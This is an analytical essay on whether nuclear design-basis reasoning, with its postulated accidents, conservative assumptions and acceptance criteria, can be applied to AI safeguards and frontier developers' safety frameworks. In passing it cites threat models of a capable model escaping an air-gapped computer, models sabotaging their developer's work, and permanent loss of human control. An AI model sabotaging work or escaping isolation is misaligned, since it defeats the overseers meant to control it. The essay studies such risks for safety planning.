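# Can design-basis reasoning be applied to safeguards for advanced AI?

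## What is a design basis, and what lies beyond it?

A design basis is the stated set of events, conditions or attackers that a system's protection must withstand. Engineers use the term mostly for nuclear plants. They cannot protect a plant against everything, so they specify what it must withstand, such as a burst pipe of a certain size or a flood of a certain height. Security planners do the same with a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat. Anything more severe is "beyond design basis", and plant owners plan for it separately, usually to a less demanding standard. Developers of advanced AI face a similar problem, because no safeguard against dangerous behaviour or dangerous uses of their models works against everything. Whether they can set a design basis the way nuclear engineers do is an open question, because the record of what AI systems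 can do covers only a few years and changes with each new model.

eCFR's *Part 50*, a chapter of the US government's online code of regulations, legally defines design bases as the functions that a piece of equipment must perform, together with the values that designers have chosen as "reference bounds for design". Designers may take those values from accepted good practice or from an analysis of a postulated accident. The values set a boundary called the envelope, which for a reactor is marked by pipe sizes, wave heights and ground motions. For AI, the envelope would be the range of model capabilities, uses or adversaries that developers build the safeguards to handle.

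### A broken coolant pipe

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps drive water round a closed loop at very high pressure to keep the fuel cool. The fuel is pellets of uranium oxide inside long thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding, which are the first barrier between the radioactive material and the outside world. Suppose the largest pipe in the loop breaks in two, and most of the water soon pours out of both ends. The chain reaction stops, but the fission products in the fuel keep decaying, which produces heat at about 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first and still more than 1 per cent an hour later. Without water the cladding overheats, reacts with steam, turns brittle and may shatter. Emergency pumps and tanks have to get water back onto the fuel before that happens.

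A plant's owner must show by calculation that the emergency cooling system would cope with a broken pipe. This makes the break a design-basis accident, meaning a postulated accident that the plant must be shown to survive within fixed limits. The US rule, eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, covers breaks of every size up to a complete break of the largest pipe. A smaller break can leave the fuel hotter, so the owner must analyse enough break sizes and locations to be confident of having found the worst case.

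The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. An owner may follow the fixed method in eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, which assumes the reactor has been running at 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for instrument errors. It sets the heat from fission products at 1.2 times the figure in a 1971 industry standard, which already assumes the reactor has been running forever. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.224, so the emergency system has to remove about 22 per cent more of this heat than the standard would give at licensed power. The method also assumes there is always enough steam to react with the hot cladding. If jammed coolant pumps would leave the fuel hotter than freely spinning ones while the core refills, it assumes the pumps have jammed. For some breaks, it treats emergency water as lost if it arrives while steam is still rushing out.

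The analysis must also assume that a safety system fails. The owner must examine how the emergency equipment can fail and may count only on what is left after the "most damaging single failure". For example, if a diesel generator does not start, the pump that depends on it does not run either, and the remaining equipment has to do the whole job. Under the general design criteria for US plants, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 50*, several failures that follow from one occurrence count as one failure.

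The calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). This is an acceptance criterion, a fixed limit that must hold during a design-basis event, and a design that exceeds it by even one degree fails. The eCFR rule sets four more criteria. Oxidation may not use up more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the reaction may not produce more than 1 per cent of the hydrogen that would be released if all the cladding reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can still cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the long-lived radioactivity left in the core requires.

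So far the design basis has a postulated event (the broken pipe), conservative assumptions (the extra heat, the failed diesel) and an acceptance criterion (2,200 °F). It needs a fourth part, a plan for anything worse, because the calculation does not cover two emergency systems failing for unrelated reasons, or the reactor vessel splitting instead of a pipe.

### Margins and probabilities

Safety margin is the distance between the conditions that engineers expect and the conditions at which protection fails. In the pipe example, to use invented figures, a realistic calculation might put the cladding at 1,600 °F and the pessimistic one at 2,100 °F, against a limit of 2,200 °F. The margin is then the 500 degrees added by the pessimistic assumptions, plus the 100 degrees between that result and the limit, plus however many degrees above the limit the cladding can actually withstand.

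That last piece depends on knowing how the metal fails, and that knowledge can change. *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, proposed new limits after research found further ways for cladding to turn brittle in this accident. The 22 per cent of extra heat does not account for a mechanism nobody had noticed. The eCFR rule has a procedure for the more ordinary problem of errors in the calculation itself. If a correction shifts the peak temperature by more than 50 °F, the owner has 30 days to report it and propose a schedule for redoing the analysis.

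All of this is deterministic analysis, which tests whether a system passes or fails against a fixed list of postulated events, without estimating how likely those events are. The alternative is probabilistic analysis, which estimates total risk from the likelihood and consequences of many accident sequences. In its simplest form, total risk is R = Σ fᵢcᵢ, where fᵢ is the yearly frequency of sequence i and cᵢ is the harm it causes.

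A simple example shows what the second method can detect. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation, and each of two cooling systems fails to start one time in 100. If the systems fail independently, both fail in one break out of 10,000, and the core loses cooling once in 100 million years. If they share a basement, and a problem there also disables both in one break out of 1,000, the core loses cooling about once in 9 million years, eleven times as often. Both plants would get the same result on a pass-or-fail test unless somebody had identified the shared basement as a hazard. A probabilistic calculation can show how much the risks differ, but only if somebody has identified that hazard and can estimate its probability.

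In practice the two methods are used together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from the organisation SaferAI, compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates of the wider risk. Even the pipe calculation can mix the two. Instead of using the fixed recipe, an owner may model the accident realistically, provided that the result accounts for the uncertainty and still shows what the eCFR rule calls "a high level of probability" that the limits hold.

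Probability also matters earlier, when people decide what belongs on the list. For natural hazards, the criteria in CustomsMobile start from the worst event on record near the site and add a margin because the record is short and inaccurate. Estimating future floods from past ones assumes stationarity, meaning that the probability distribution of a hazard does not change over time. An estimate of a "once in 10,000 years" wave is of little use if the sea behaves differently next century than it did during the period on record.

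### The levels of defence

Nuclear engineers arrange several layers of protection so that the failure of one, such as the emergency pumps, does not cause disaster. They call this defence in depth. Liu (2025), in *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events*, matches five such levels to plant states and to how many times a year a single reactor might enter each state. Yuxin Liu is a civil engineer at the reactor company Candu Energy. Canadian and American regulators use the same scheme in their joint guidance.

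| Level | State of the plant | Expected frequency per reactor | Design basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal operation | Continuous | Within |
| 2 | Foreseeable upsets, such as loss of power from the grid | More than once in 100 years | Within |
| 3 | Design-basis accidents, such as the broken coolant pipe | Once in 100 to once in 100,000 years | Within |
| 4 | Design extension conditions: worse accidents that designers still analyse | Less than once in 100,000 years | Beyond |
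| 5 | Conditions that designers regard as practically eliminated | Less than once in 100,000 years, with no lower bound | Beyond |

The boundary of the design basis lies between levels 3 and 4. Up to level 3, the designer must provide a conservative calculation and meet a fixed limit. At level 4, Liu notes, the designer may use relaxed codes and acceptance criteria, and the aim shifts towards keeping radioactive releases small. At level 5 there is no agreed event to calculate.

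American practice has a similar gradient. Station blackout, the loss of all alternating current at a plant, was not among the original design-basis events, but experience and risk studies led the regulator to add a separate rule requiring plants to withstand a blackout for a specified time and recover. In NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026, the Commission argues that such events need only a graded treatment, not the full design-basis one. According to its slides for a public meeting in August, NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), analysts keep to the traditional conservative methods for design-basis events. For beyond-design-basis events, they may assume realistic conditions and working equipment, except for anything the event itself disables, but must examine the main uncertainties and any "cliff-edge effects", points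 at which slightly worse conditions lead to a sudden and much worse outcome. Still rarer events get no regulatory treatment unless a regulation already names them.

The proposal would sort events into these bins by how often their initiating events occur. The NRC acknowledges that it would also allow some events to be excluded as not credible. This is a sensible way to save effort if the frequencies are right. The agency estimated that it would publish the final rule in December 2026.

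### Fukushima

An exceedance is an event, model or attacker outside the envelope, or the failure of an assumption the envelope depends on. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, for example, had a design tsunami height of 4 metres, later 5.7 metres. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a wave of about 14 metres over the site.

The earthquake's peak ground acceleration of 0.56 g had already exceeded the design value of 0.46 g. The three operating reactors still shut down as intended, and the emergency diesel generators took over when outside power failed. The plant had margin against shaking, and Liu thinks the excess may have done no direct damage. Flooding leaves less margin, because a diesel generator that works just above the flood line is useless below it. The wave flooded the reactor and turbine buildings and disabled the diesels, power distribution and control equipment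 together. Units 1 to 3 lost core cooling and melted down, and hydrogen explosions followed. Units 5 and 6, which stood on higher ground, kept diesel power and their cores stayed cool.

A spare generator protects against the failure of one generator, but not against a flood that reaches both, as in the shared basement of the toy case. The American criteria would count the loss of all those flooded machines as a single failure, because one occurrence caused it. But that definition helps only if the designer has included a wave of that size among the events the plant must withstand. After the accident, the industry brought design extension conditions into its planning for severe natural hazards.

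Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania in 1979, shows the other way an accident can go beyond a design basis. By Liu's account, it began when a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The leak was far smaller than one from a severed main pipe and well within what the designers had prepared for. But they had assumed that emergency cooling, once running, would keep running. The operators misread the water level, concluded that the core was covered and stopped the injection of cooling water, and part of the core melted. Hydrogen then burned inside the containment, the building around the reactor, but the pressure stayed within that building's own design basis. This later layer of protection held, and the neighbours received negligible doses of radiation.

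### Safeguards for AI models

An AI safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or its own behaviour. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters on inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for abuse, and protect the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. A model generation is a newly trained model, or family of models, that replaces the previous one, often within months. Its abilities can differ considerably from its predecessor's, and its developer learns much of what it can do by testing it after training.

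The big AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards and to decisions such as whether to release a model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are required, such as the ability to give an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. Some researchers also want a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

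None of this is yet a design basis in the sense used in the coolant pipe example. Touzet and colleagues object that most public attempts to estimate AI risk only measure what models can do, although a capability is a source of risk and not the risk itself. The risk also depends on who wants to use the capability, against what target and by what route. In reactor terms (the comparison is not theirs), a capability score is more like the power level, which is an input to the cooling calculation, than the cladding temperature, which is its result.

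An invented example shows what a full design basis for one safeguard might include. The postulated event is that a person with some training in biology tries to get a model's help with a weapon. The conservative assumptions include that this person is patient, holds several accounts and has already found a way past one of the filters. The acceptance criterion is a limit on how much useful help the person gets. This criterion would be hard to write, since nobody has a numerical limit for dangerous advice comparable to the 2,200 °F limit on fuel cladding temperature in nuclear reactors. The developer has also decided in advance what to do if a model turns out to be more capable, or an attacker more skilled, than the design basis assumes.

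There are two opposing positions on whether developers should set protection for advanced AI in this way. One is that they should state an explicit envelope of capabilities, uses and adversaries, test the safeguards against it on pessimistic assumptions, and prepare separately for events that exceed it. The other is that the method has no sound basis in AI, because AI has no stable distribution of hazards. On this view, an envelope based on last year's models and misuse is already out of date, and passing a test against it gives false comfort. Few people have argued either position under the name of design basis. Touzet and colleagues make many of the points a sceptic would need, since they stress the lack of historical data on AI and the opacity of systems that developers grow from data and computing power rather than assemble from parts they understand. They nevertheless want AI governance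 to combine deterministic and probabilistic requirements, as other industries do, and they call for research into provably safe systems because present models cannot support the strong guarantees that the deterministic requirements need.

The coolant pipe example partly supports each side. The calculation does not use the frequency of pipe breaks, so a design basis does not need a stable distribution, at least at that stage. But the engineers who wrote the rule had a natural limit on the size of break to consider, because every reactor has a largest pipe and its size does not change from year to year. Nobody has identified a comparable limit for the abilities of an AI model that does not exist yet.

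## Does a design basis need a stable record of past hazards?

Engineers can analyse a broken coolant pipe without knowing how often pipes break, but they cannot choose the height of a sea wall without some idea of how often high waves arrive. The objection that design bases assume stationarity, meaning that the pattern of hazards does not change over time, therefore applies only to those whose numbers come from records of past hazards.

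Planners set a design basis in three main ways. For floods and earthquakes, they estimate from past events how often each severity occurs, and choose a severity rare enough to accept. For early reactors, they postulated the worst accident they thought physically possible and asked whether the plant could contain it. For a design basis threat, they judge what attackers would be able to do, because attackers choose when to act and do not strike at a steady rate. Only the first method needs a frequency distribution. Some methods for natural hazards also use past events without working out a frequency, such as the American practice of adding a margin to the worst event on record.

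### The life of a sea wall

A 100-year flood is one that happens once in 100 years on average, so its chance in any single year is 1 in 100. A wall stands for decades, though, and its owner wants to know the chance of at least one such flood in all that time. If T is the average interval in years, the chance of getting through one year without the flood is 1 − 1/T. If that chance is the same every year, and one year's weather does not affect the next, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − 1/T)ⁿ. The chance of at least one flood is what remains:

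P = 1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ

A 100-year flood therefore has a 26 per cent chance of occurring in 30 years and a 63 per cent chance of occurring in 100. A planner can also start with an acceptable risk and use the formula to find which flood the wall must withstand. Rootzén and Katz (2013) calculate in *Design Life Level* that the wall must withstand the 975-year flood to keep the risk over 50 years down to 5 per cent.

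All of this depends on T staying the same. According to the UK government's *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, current estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surges all rely on that assumption. Average sea level is the only quantity that British practice routinely treats as changing.

If the hazard changes, each year t needs its own probability, pₜ, and the chance of getting through all the years is the product of the yearly chances:

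P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose the yearly probability starts at 1 per cent. The table compares a hazard that stays there with one that doubles every year.

| Year | Constant hazard: chance of at least one event so far | Doubling hazard: probability in that year | Doubling hazard: chance of at least one event so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2% | 3.0% |
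| 3 | 3.0% | 4% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 8% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 16% | 28.0% |

To bring the five-year risk of the doubling hazard back to 5 per cent, an engineer would have to start from a first-year probability of about 1 in 610, compared with a yearly probability of 1 in 98 for a constant hazard. The doubling cannot go on for long, because a probability that starts at 1 per cent would reach 128 per cent in the eighth year. Anyone who uses such a trend must therefore decide when it levels off, which may not be possible to tell from the first five years of data.

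The arithmetic, then, does not need stationarity. It needs a probability for every future year, which is harder to come by.

Rootzén and Katz set a design basis for a changing hazard, which they call the design life level. The planner chooses the years in which the structure will be in service and an acceptable chance that the hazard will exceed the design level at least once in those years, then calculates that level. Their example is an imaginary dike, where the typical yearly peak and the spread around it both grow by 0.2 per cent a year. For service from 2015 to 2064 at a 5 per cent risk, the dike must withstand 11.5 metres of water. An engineer who ignored the trend would build for 10.9 metres. A dike that enters service 50 years later needs 12.6 metres for the same risk, so the planner has to know which years the structure will be in service as well as how many.

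The return period, or average wait for a flood of a given size, is an awkward measure when the hazard is changing. For a flood above 11.5 metres, it is 251 years if the trend continues indefinitely, but 788 years if the trend stops in 2064. That difference comes entirely from what happens after the dike has gone out of service, so it should not matter to the person building it.

The method is reliable only if the trend is forecast well. Rootzén and Katz also apply it to winter rainfall at Manjimup in Western Australia, using 75 years of measurements, and estimate that the heaviest daily rainfall between 2011 and 2060 has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 121 millimetres. The standard error of 36 millimetres covers only the uncertainty in fitting the model, not the doubt about whether the trend is a straight line. A straight line and a curve can be nearly identical over the recorded years and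 then diverge. Their advice includes planning from the start for later changes to the structure and taking smaller risks where the model is doubtful, though they admit they cannot say how much smaller.

### The argument over stationarity

Rootzén and Katz wrote during a dispute among hydrologists. In *Stationarity is dead* (2008), Milly, Betancourt and colleagues had argued that climate change was already altering rivers and rainfall so widely that stationarity should no longer be the default assumption in water planning. They estimated in a summary of the paper that the world spends more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, most of it on works that must last for decades.

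Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, replied that stationarity was "immortal". They point out that a stationary river can still rise and fall a great deal from year to year, because only the statistics of its behaviour have to stay fixed. They also argue that a non-stationary model needs a definite rule for how those statistics change over time, which modellers can derive from logic, mathematics or physics and must check against data. For example, if records show how fast a city has paved over a river's catchment, a hydrologist can build that change into the model.

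They use a short piece of algebra to show that an unpredictable shift in the mean can be treated as a wider distribution that is itself stationary. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly peak varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and that the mean itself moves at random, also with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The combined peak then has a fixed mean and a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 metres. The planner builds higher because of the extra uncertainty but does not have to forecast a trend.

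A model with a trend also has more quantities to estimate from the same data. Its estimates will be less biased but more scattered if the trend is right, and both more biased and more scattered if it is wrong. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, tested this by adding the missing margins of error to three published studies of American rivers. They concluded that a model with a trend may be no more accurate in practice when the trend comes only from fitting a curve to the record, with no known mechanism behind it. They would keep the stationary model and state its uncertainty in full.

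Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'*, conceded that every such model needs a stationary random part. In their notation the river's behaviour is Z = a + bz, where z is stationary noise and human influence may change a and b over time. They also conceded that climate models are too unreliable to serve as forecasts on their own. But they pointed out that critics who recommended "larger uncertainty" for the future were themselves changing the distribution, which is what non-stationarity means. They warned against waiting for proof, because a real trend can stay hidden in the noise of a river record for decades while engineers go on building for the old climate. They did not think anyone had found a replacement for stationarity.

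The two sides were closer than their titles suggest, but they still disagreed about what to assume by default when physics shows that a change is under way and nobody can say how large it will be. None of them wrote about AI, but AI developers lack the rule that Montanari and Koutsoyiannis ask for, since nobody has an accepted formula that links a measurable property of models to the yearly probability of harm. Their fallback of a wider distribution also suits AI poorly. A hydrologist can estimate its spread from decades of yearly peaks, whereas an AI developer has only a few years of incidents, many of them involving models that have since been replaced. The warning about hidden trends applies differently too, because AI models are obviously becoming more capable and only the effect on the probability of harm is unclear, whereas a river's trend may itself be too faint to see.

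### The maximum credible accident

Reactor designers in the early 1950s had no comparable record. McCullough, Mills and Teller noted in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors* that there had so far been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences, so designers could not estimate how often such accidents happen by counting past ones.

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up a committee in 1947 to review the safety of new reactors. Edward Teller, the physicist who chaired it, said that trial and error was out of the question and that the trials "had to be on paper". According to NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, the committee challenged each designer to imagine the worst plausible mishap and show in a report that the reactor would prevent it or limit its effects. People soon called this mishap the maximum credible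 accident.

The first civilian reactor went through this procedure because North Carolina State College wanted to put it on a busy campus. The committee asked about a runaway chain reaction and releases caused by fire, sabotage or an earthquake. The college proposed a type of reactor whose core physics strongly limits any runaway, and added interlocks and very dense concrete shielding. The AEC agreed to supply the fuel once the college had dealt with the main design questions, but delivered it only after the college had settled the rest and the plant had passed a final inspection. The reactor started up in September 1953. Because the safety argument relied on the core's physical limit on a runaway, which engineers could calculate, nobody needed an accident rate.

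For the larger power reactors that followed, three things bounded the accident: the fuel, the containment building, and distance. A reactor cannot release more radioactive material than it contains, and engineers can calculate that amount from the reactor's power and how long it has run. According to the NRC's description of the siting reviews, analysts generally assumed that much of the core had melted and released its fission products into the containment building, but that the building stayed intact and leaked only at its design rate. From that leak, they could calculate the radiation dose at various distances, and so how far away people had to live. In 1962, the AEC published a standard method for calculating these distances.

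Only the fuel inventory was a purely physical limit. The assumption that the building would hold depended on engineering, and deciding which accidents were "credible" depended on judgment. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how much was still unknown in the mid-1950s, including how radiation affects reactor materials and how water reacts with uranium. The AEC could not write universal standards, so it judged applications case by case. The chairman of its safety advisers told Congress in 1956 that deciding that a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

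That judgment was not always impartial, because the AEC was also required by law to promote nuclear power. In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a new design, on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC granted the construction permit even though its own advisers had reservations. Walker and Wellock treat the case as evidence that the agency's ambition to promote the industry could influence its view of safety.

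### What happened when the building could fail

In 1957 the AEC published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known by its report number, WASH-740. The study calculated the effects of the worst possible accidents at a typical reactor with a heat output of 500 megawatts. It estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage if the reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed.

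People wanted to know how likely this was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how badly the attempts to answer went. The AEC polled experts and settled on about one chance in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. When Brookhaven National Laboratory updated the study in the mid-1960s, it estimated much worse consequences because reactors had become larger and held more fission products. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new estimate as 45,000 deaths.

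The AEC commissioned a formal estimate of the probability to put that number in context. Working from limited operating data, a contractor could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that could mean two major accidents a year. A second estimate, which relied more on judgment, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. The two results differed by a factor of at least 200,000. Wellock reports that the AEC's staff found them useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

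In the 1960s engineers could calculate the consequences of a reactor accident far better than its probability. They could design without knowing the probability as long as they could assume the containment would hold, but in 1966 that assumption failed. While reviewing construction permits for large plants at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, experts realised that the melted core of a reactor that large might have enough energy to burn through its vessel and then breach the building. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that until then "the consequence of even the worst accident was zero". Afterwards, he said, they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable.

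The AEC's main answer was to make emergency cooling so reliable that the core would not melt, which is why the cooling system in the coolant pipe example has to meet such strict rules. Wellock shows this change in successive drafts of the general design criteria. The 1965 draft required containment to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling. By 1967 the criteria required only a "substantial margin" for such a failure and included many new requirements for backup equipment.

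This history counts against a simple version of the sceptic's case, since engineers set workable design bases with almost no operating record. It also shows that a bound can become invalid without any accident. When engineers built larger reactors of the same kind, they could no longer rely on an assumption that had seemed safe for small ones.

### What would bound the worst case for AI?

A harder objection is that AI developers have neither a stable record of harm from which to estimate frequencies nor an accepted physical limit on the worst that a model could do. Flood planners have at least a partial record, and early reactor engineers had a physical limit in the fuel inventory. Touzet and colleagues do not put the objection this way, but much of it rests on the lack of data and the opacity they describe. They add that watching a model in the laboratory is unlikely to make developers certain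 how it will behave elsewhere.

The nearest equivalent of a reactor's power is probably compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that go into building a model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A developer can know a model's training compute in advance, just as engineers could know a reactor's power. But engineers could use a reactor's power to calculate its stock of fission products, and then the doses outside the fence, whereas there is no agreed way to calculate harm from compute. Doubling the training compute might make a model slightly better at many harmless tasks, or it might enable the model to do a dangerous task that it couldn't do before.

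A developer could set no limit and postulate the worst outcome anyone can imagine, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI. This would meet the demand for pessimism, but probably no existing safeguard would pass, so the test would not distinguish a good design from a poor one. The reactor reviewers avoided this problem by postulating only accidents they considered credible, and for some years they could point to a containment building to justify that limit. An AI developer who did the same would be relying almost entirely on judgment. The Lake Erie permit is a reason to be wary of such judgment from an organisation that wants the project to go ahead.

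Bounds may be easier to find for narrower events. A model on a computer with no outside connection cannot send anything out, however capable it is, provided the isolation holds. The harm that one person can do with advice about a pathogen depends partly on the pathogen and on the materials within reach, which do not change with each new model. But a more capable model might find a gap in the isolation or suggest an easier route to the materials. These limits resemble the containment building more than the fuel inventory, because each depends on an assumption that someone must recheck for every larger model.

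### The model in use and the next one

Some recent models of AI risk separate two dangers that a single yearly probability would combine. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls them state hazard and step hazard, a distinction he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard is the danger of having an AI model of a given ability in the world, and it builds up each month the model remains. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown, and it builds up with each gain in capability. Gan notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly separate risk that grows with time from risk that grows with progress.

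The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control. He measures the danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the monthly rates gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. This is close to the changing-hazard formula for a sea wall when the individual probabilities are small. A hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent.

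Suppose the current model carries a state hazard of 0.2 per cent a month, and training its successor adds a step hazard of 3 per cent. (These figures are also invented.) If the successor arrives after 6 months, the cumulative hazard by then is 6 × 0.002 + 0.03 = 0.042, or a probability of about 4.1 per cent. If the developer takes 18 months to make the same improvement, the cumulative hazard is 18 × 0.002 + 0.03 = 0.066, or a probability of about 6.4 per cent. The slower schedule adds a year of state hazard without reducing the step hazard, because in Gan's model the step hazard depends on how much capability changes, not how fast.

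The slower schedule is worthwhile only if safety research in the extra year reduces the danger by more than the delay adds. Gan treats safety research as a growing stock of knowledge that scales down the hazard of every later model. In his main scenario, development at full speed carries a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, and putting safety research first reduces this to 8 per cent. These numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. His results are best read as showing how the quantities depend on one another.

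The distinction somewhat narrows the problem of stationarity for a design basis, although Gan does not draw this conclusion. While a model stays in service unchanged, its monthly hazard might be fairly steady, at least until people find new ways to misuse it. A developer could then treat that hazard much as an engineer treats a wall that must stand for a certain number of winters. Step hazard can't be treated this way, because each step from one particular model to another happens only once, and a year in which nobody trains a stronger model does not test it.

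The closest parallel in the reactor history is the move to larger plants in 1966. Reviewers found the problem with those plants while the owners were still applying for permission to build them. An AI developer often discovers such a problem only after training the model.

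## Where do AI safeguards already assume a limit, and what is gained by stating it?

Developers release models with safeguards even though nobody knows of a physical limit on what a future model could do. Each safeguard therefore depends on an assumption about how capable the model is and who will try to misuse it. A filter that stops a biology student may not stop a well-funded laboratory, and security against ordinary criminals may not keep out a foreign intelligence service. Developers state some of these assumptions in their safety frameworks and leave readers to infer the rest.

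A capability threshold marks the point where stronger protection has to begin, unlike a design basis, which is the most that the protection can withstand. If a developer sets two thresholds for the same danger, the higher one is a rough upper limit for the safeguards attached to the lower one, because the developer plans stronger safeguards from there on. There is no such limit above the highest threshold.

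*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares twelve companies' frameworks. It finds that all twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development.

### The attackers that developers have in mind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes fairly concretely the people a model might help. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. At the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a model could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that already exists. At the higher threshold, a model could enable a team with perhaps millions of dollars and some recent PhDs to develop a new weapon without recruiting one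 of the few hundred specialists who know how. The policy also has thresholds for models that might sabotage their developer's work and for models that speed up AI research.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels, High and Critical. In the passages that METR reproduces, a model reaches High for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole laboratory process without human help. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying it in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. It gave this rating because, with suitable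 tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, identifies the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm. For each route, it defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum capability a model would need for that harm to follow. For biological weapons, it assumes attackers with low to medium resources.

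The same document comes closest to setting a design basis threat in its recommendations on theft of the model's weights. Google uses a scale of security levels from the research institute RAND and recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. That level covers insiders and well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state. Google argues that the people who would gain most from help with a biological weapon are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. For cyberattacks, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but it thinks that defenders can adapt and that heavier security would hold back innovation too much. The recommendation roughly treats theft by states as "beyond design basis" for these models, though Google does not use that term.

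The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law, makes this step explicit. Signatories must name the threat actors their security has to withstand. They must also define measurable risk tiers, and under the measure that METR quotes, at least one tier must be above any the model has reached. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and a similar California law.

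The table matches the three companies' plans for managing biological weapons risk to the four parts of a design basis. The matching is an interpretation, because none of the companies organizes its plans this way.

| Part of a design basis | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postulated event | A person with basic scientific training makes a known weapon | A novice with basic relevant training makes a known weapon | An attacker with low to medium resources causes severe harm |
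| Acceptance criterion | A strong argument that catastrophe does not become significantly more likely | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | Remaining risk that Google's reviewers judge acceptable |
| Margin | No fixed figure | Safeguards start at High, before a model reaches Critical | An alert that should go off before a model reaches the critical level |
| Plan for anything worse | A higher threshold for new weapons, with protection for more kinds of use | A Critical level, with safeguards during development as well | Safeguards that Google may choose once a model gets there |

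### What counts as passing

The postulated attackers are the best-developed part, and the acceptance criteria are the weakest. Each criterion depends on a word such as "significantly", "sufficiently" or "acceptable", and the company that wants to release the model decides what the word means. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. Anthropic's stated reason for the vague wording is that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough, so it asks for a convincing argument instead of a fixed result.

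The companies do fix their point of comparison. They count help from a model as dangerous only if it exceeds what people could get without it. OpenAI compares its High level for biology with the tools available in 2021, Google compares its misuse levels with a world that has no generative AI, and Anthropic's example for new weapons is a world with only the best models of 2023. Without a fixed comparison, the standard would weaken every year, because a model that gave an amateur a great deal of help would look harmless as soon as competing models gave the same help.

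Google lets some of this slippage back in later, when its reviewers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They may consider whether another company has already released a similar model with weaker safeguards, since one more such model then adds little risk. Anthropic permits the same kind of argument, but its board and an independent trust must approve any decision in which it plays a major part, and the company promises to admit when the absolute risk is high. Some of Anthropic's caution also depends on its competitors. For example, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

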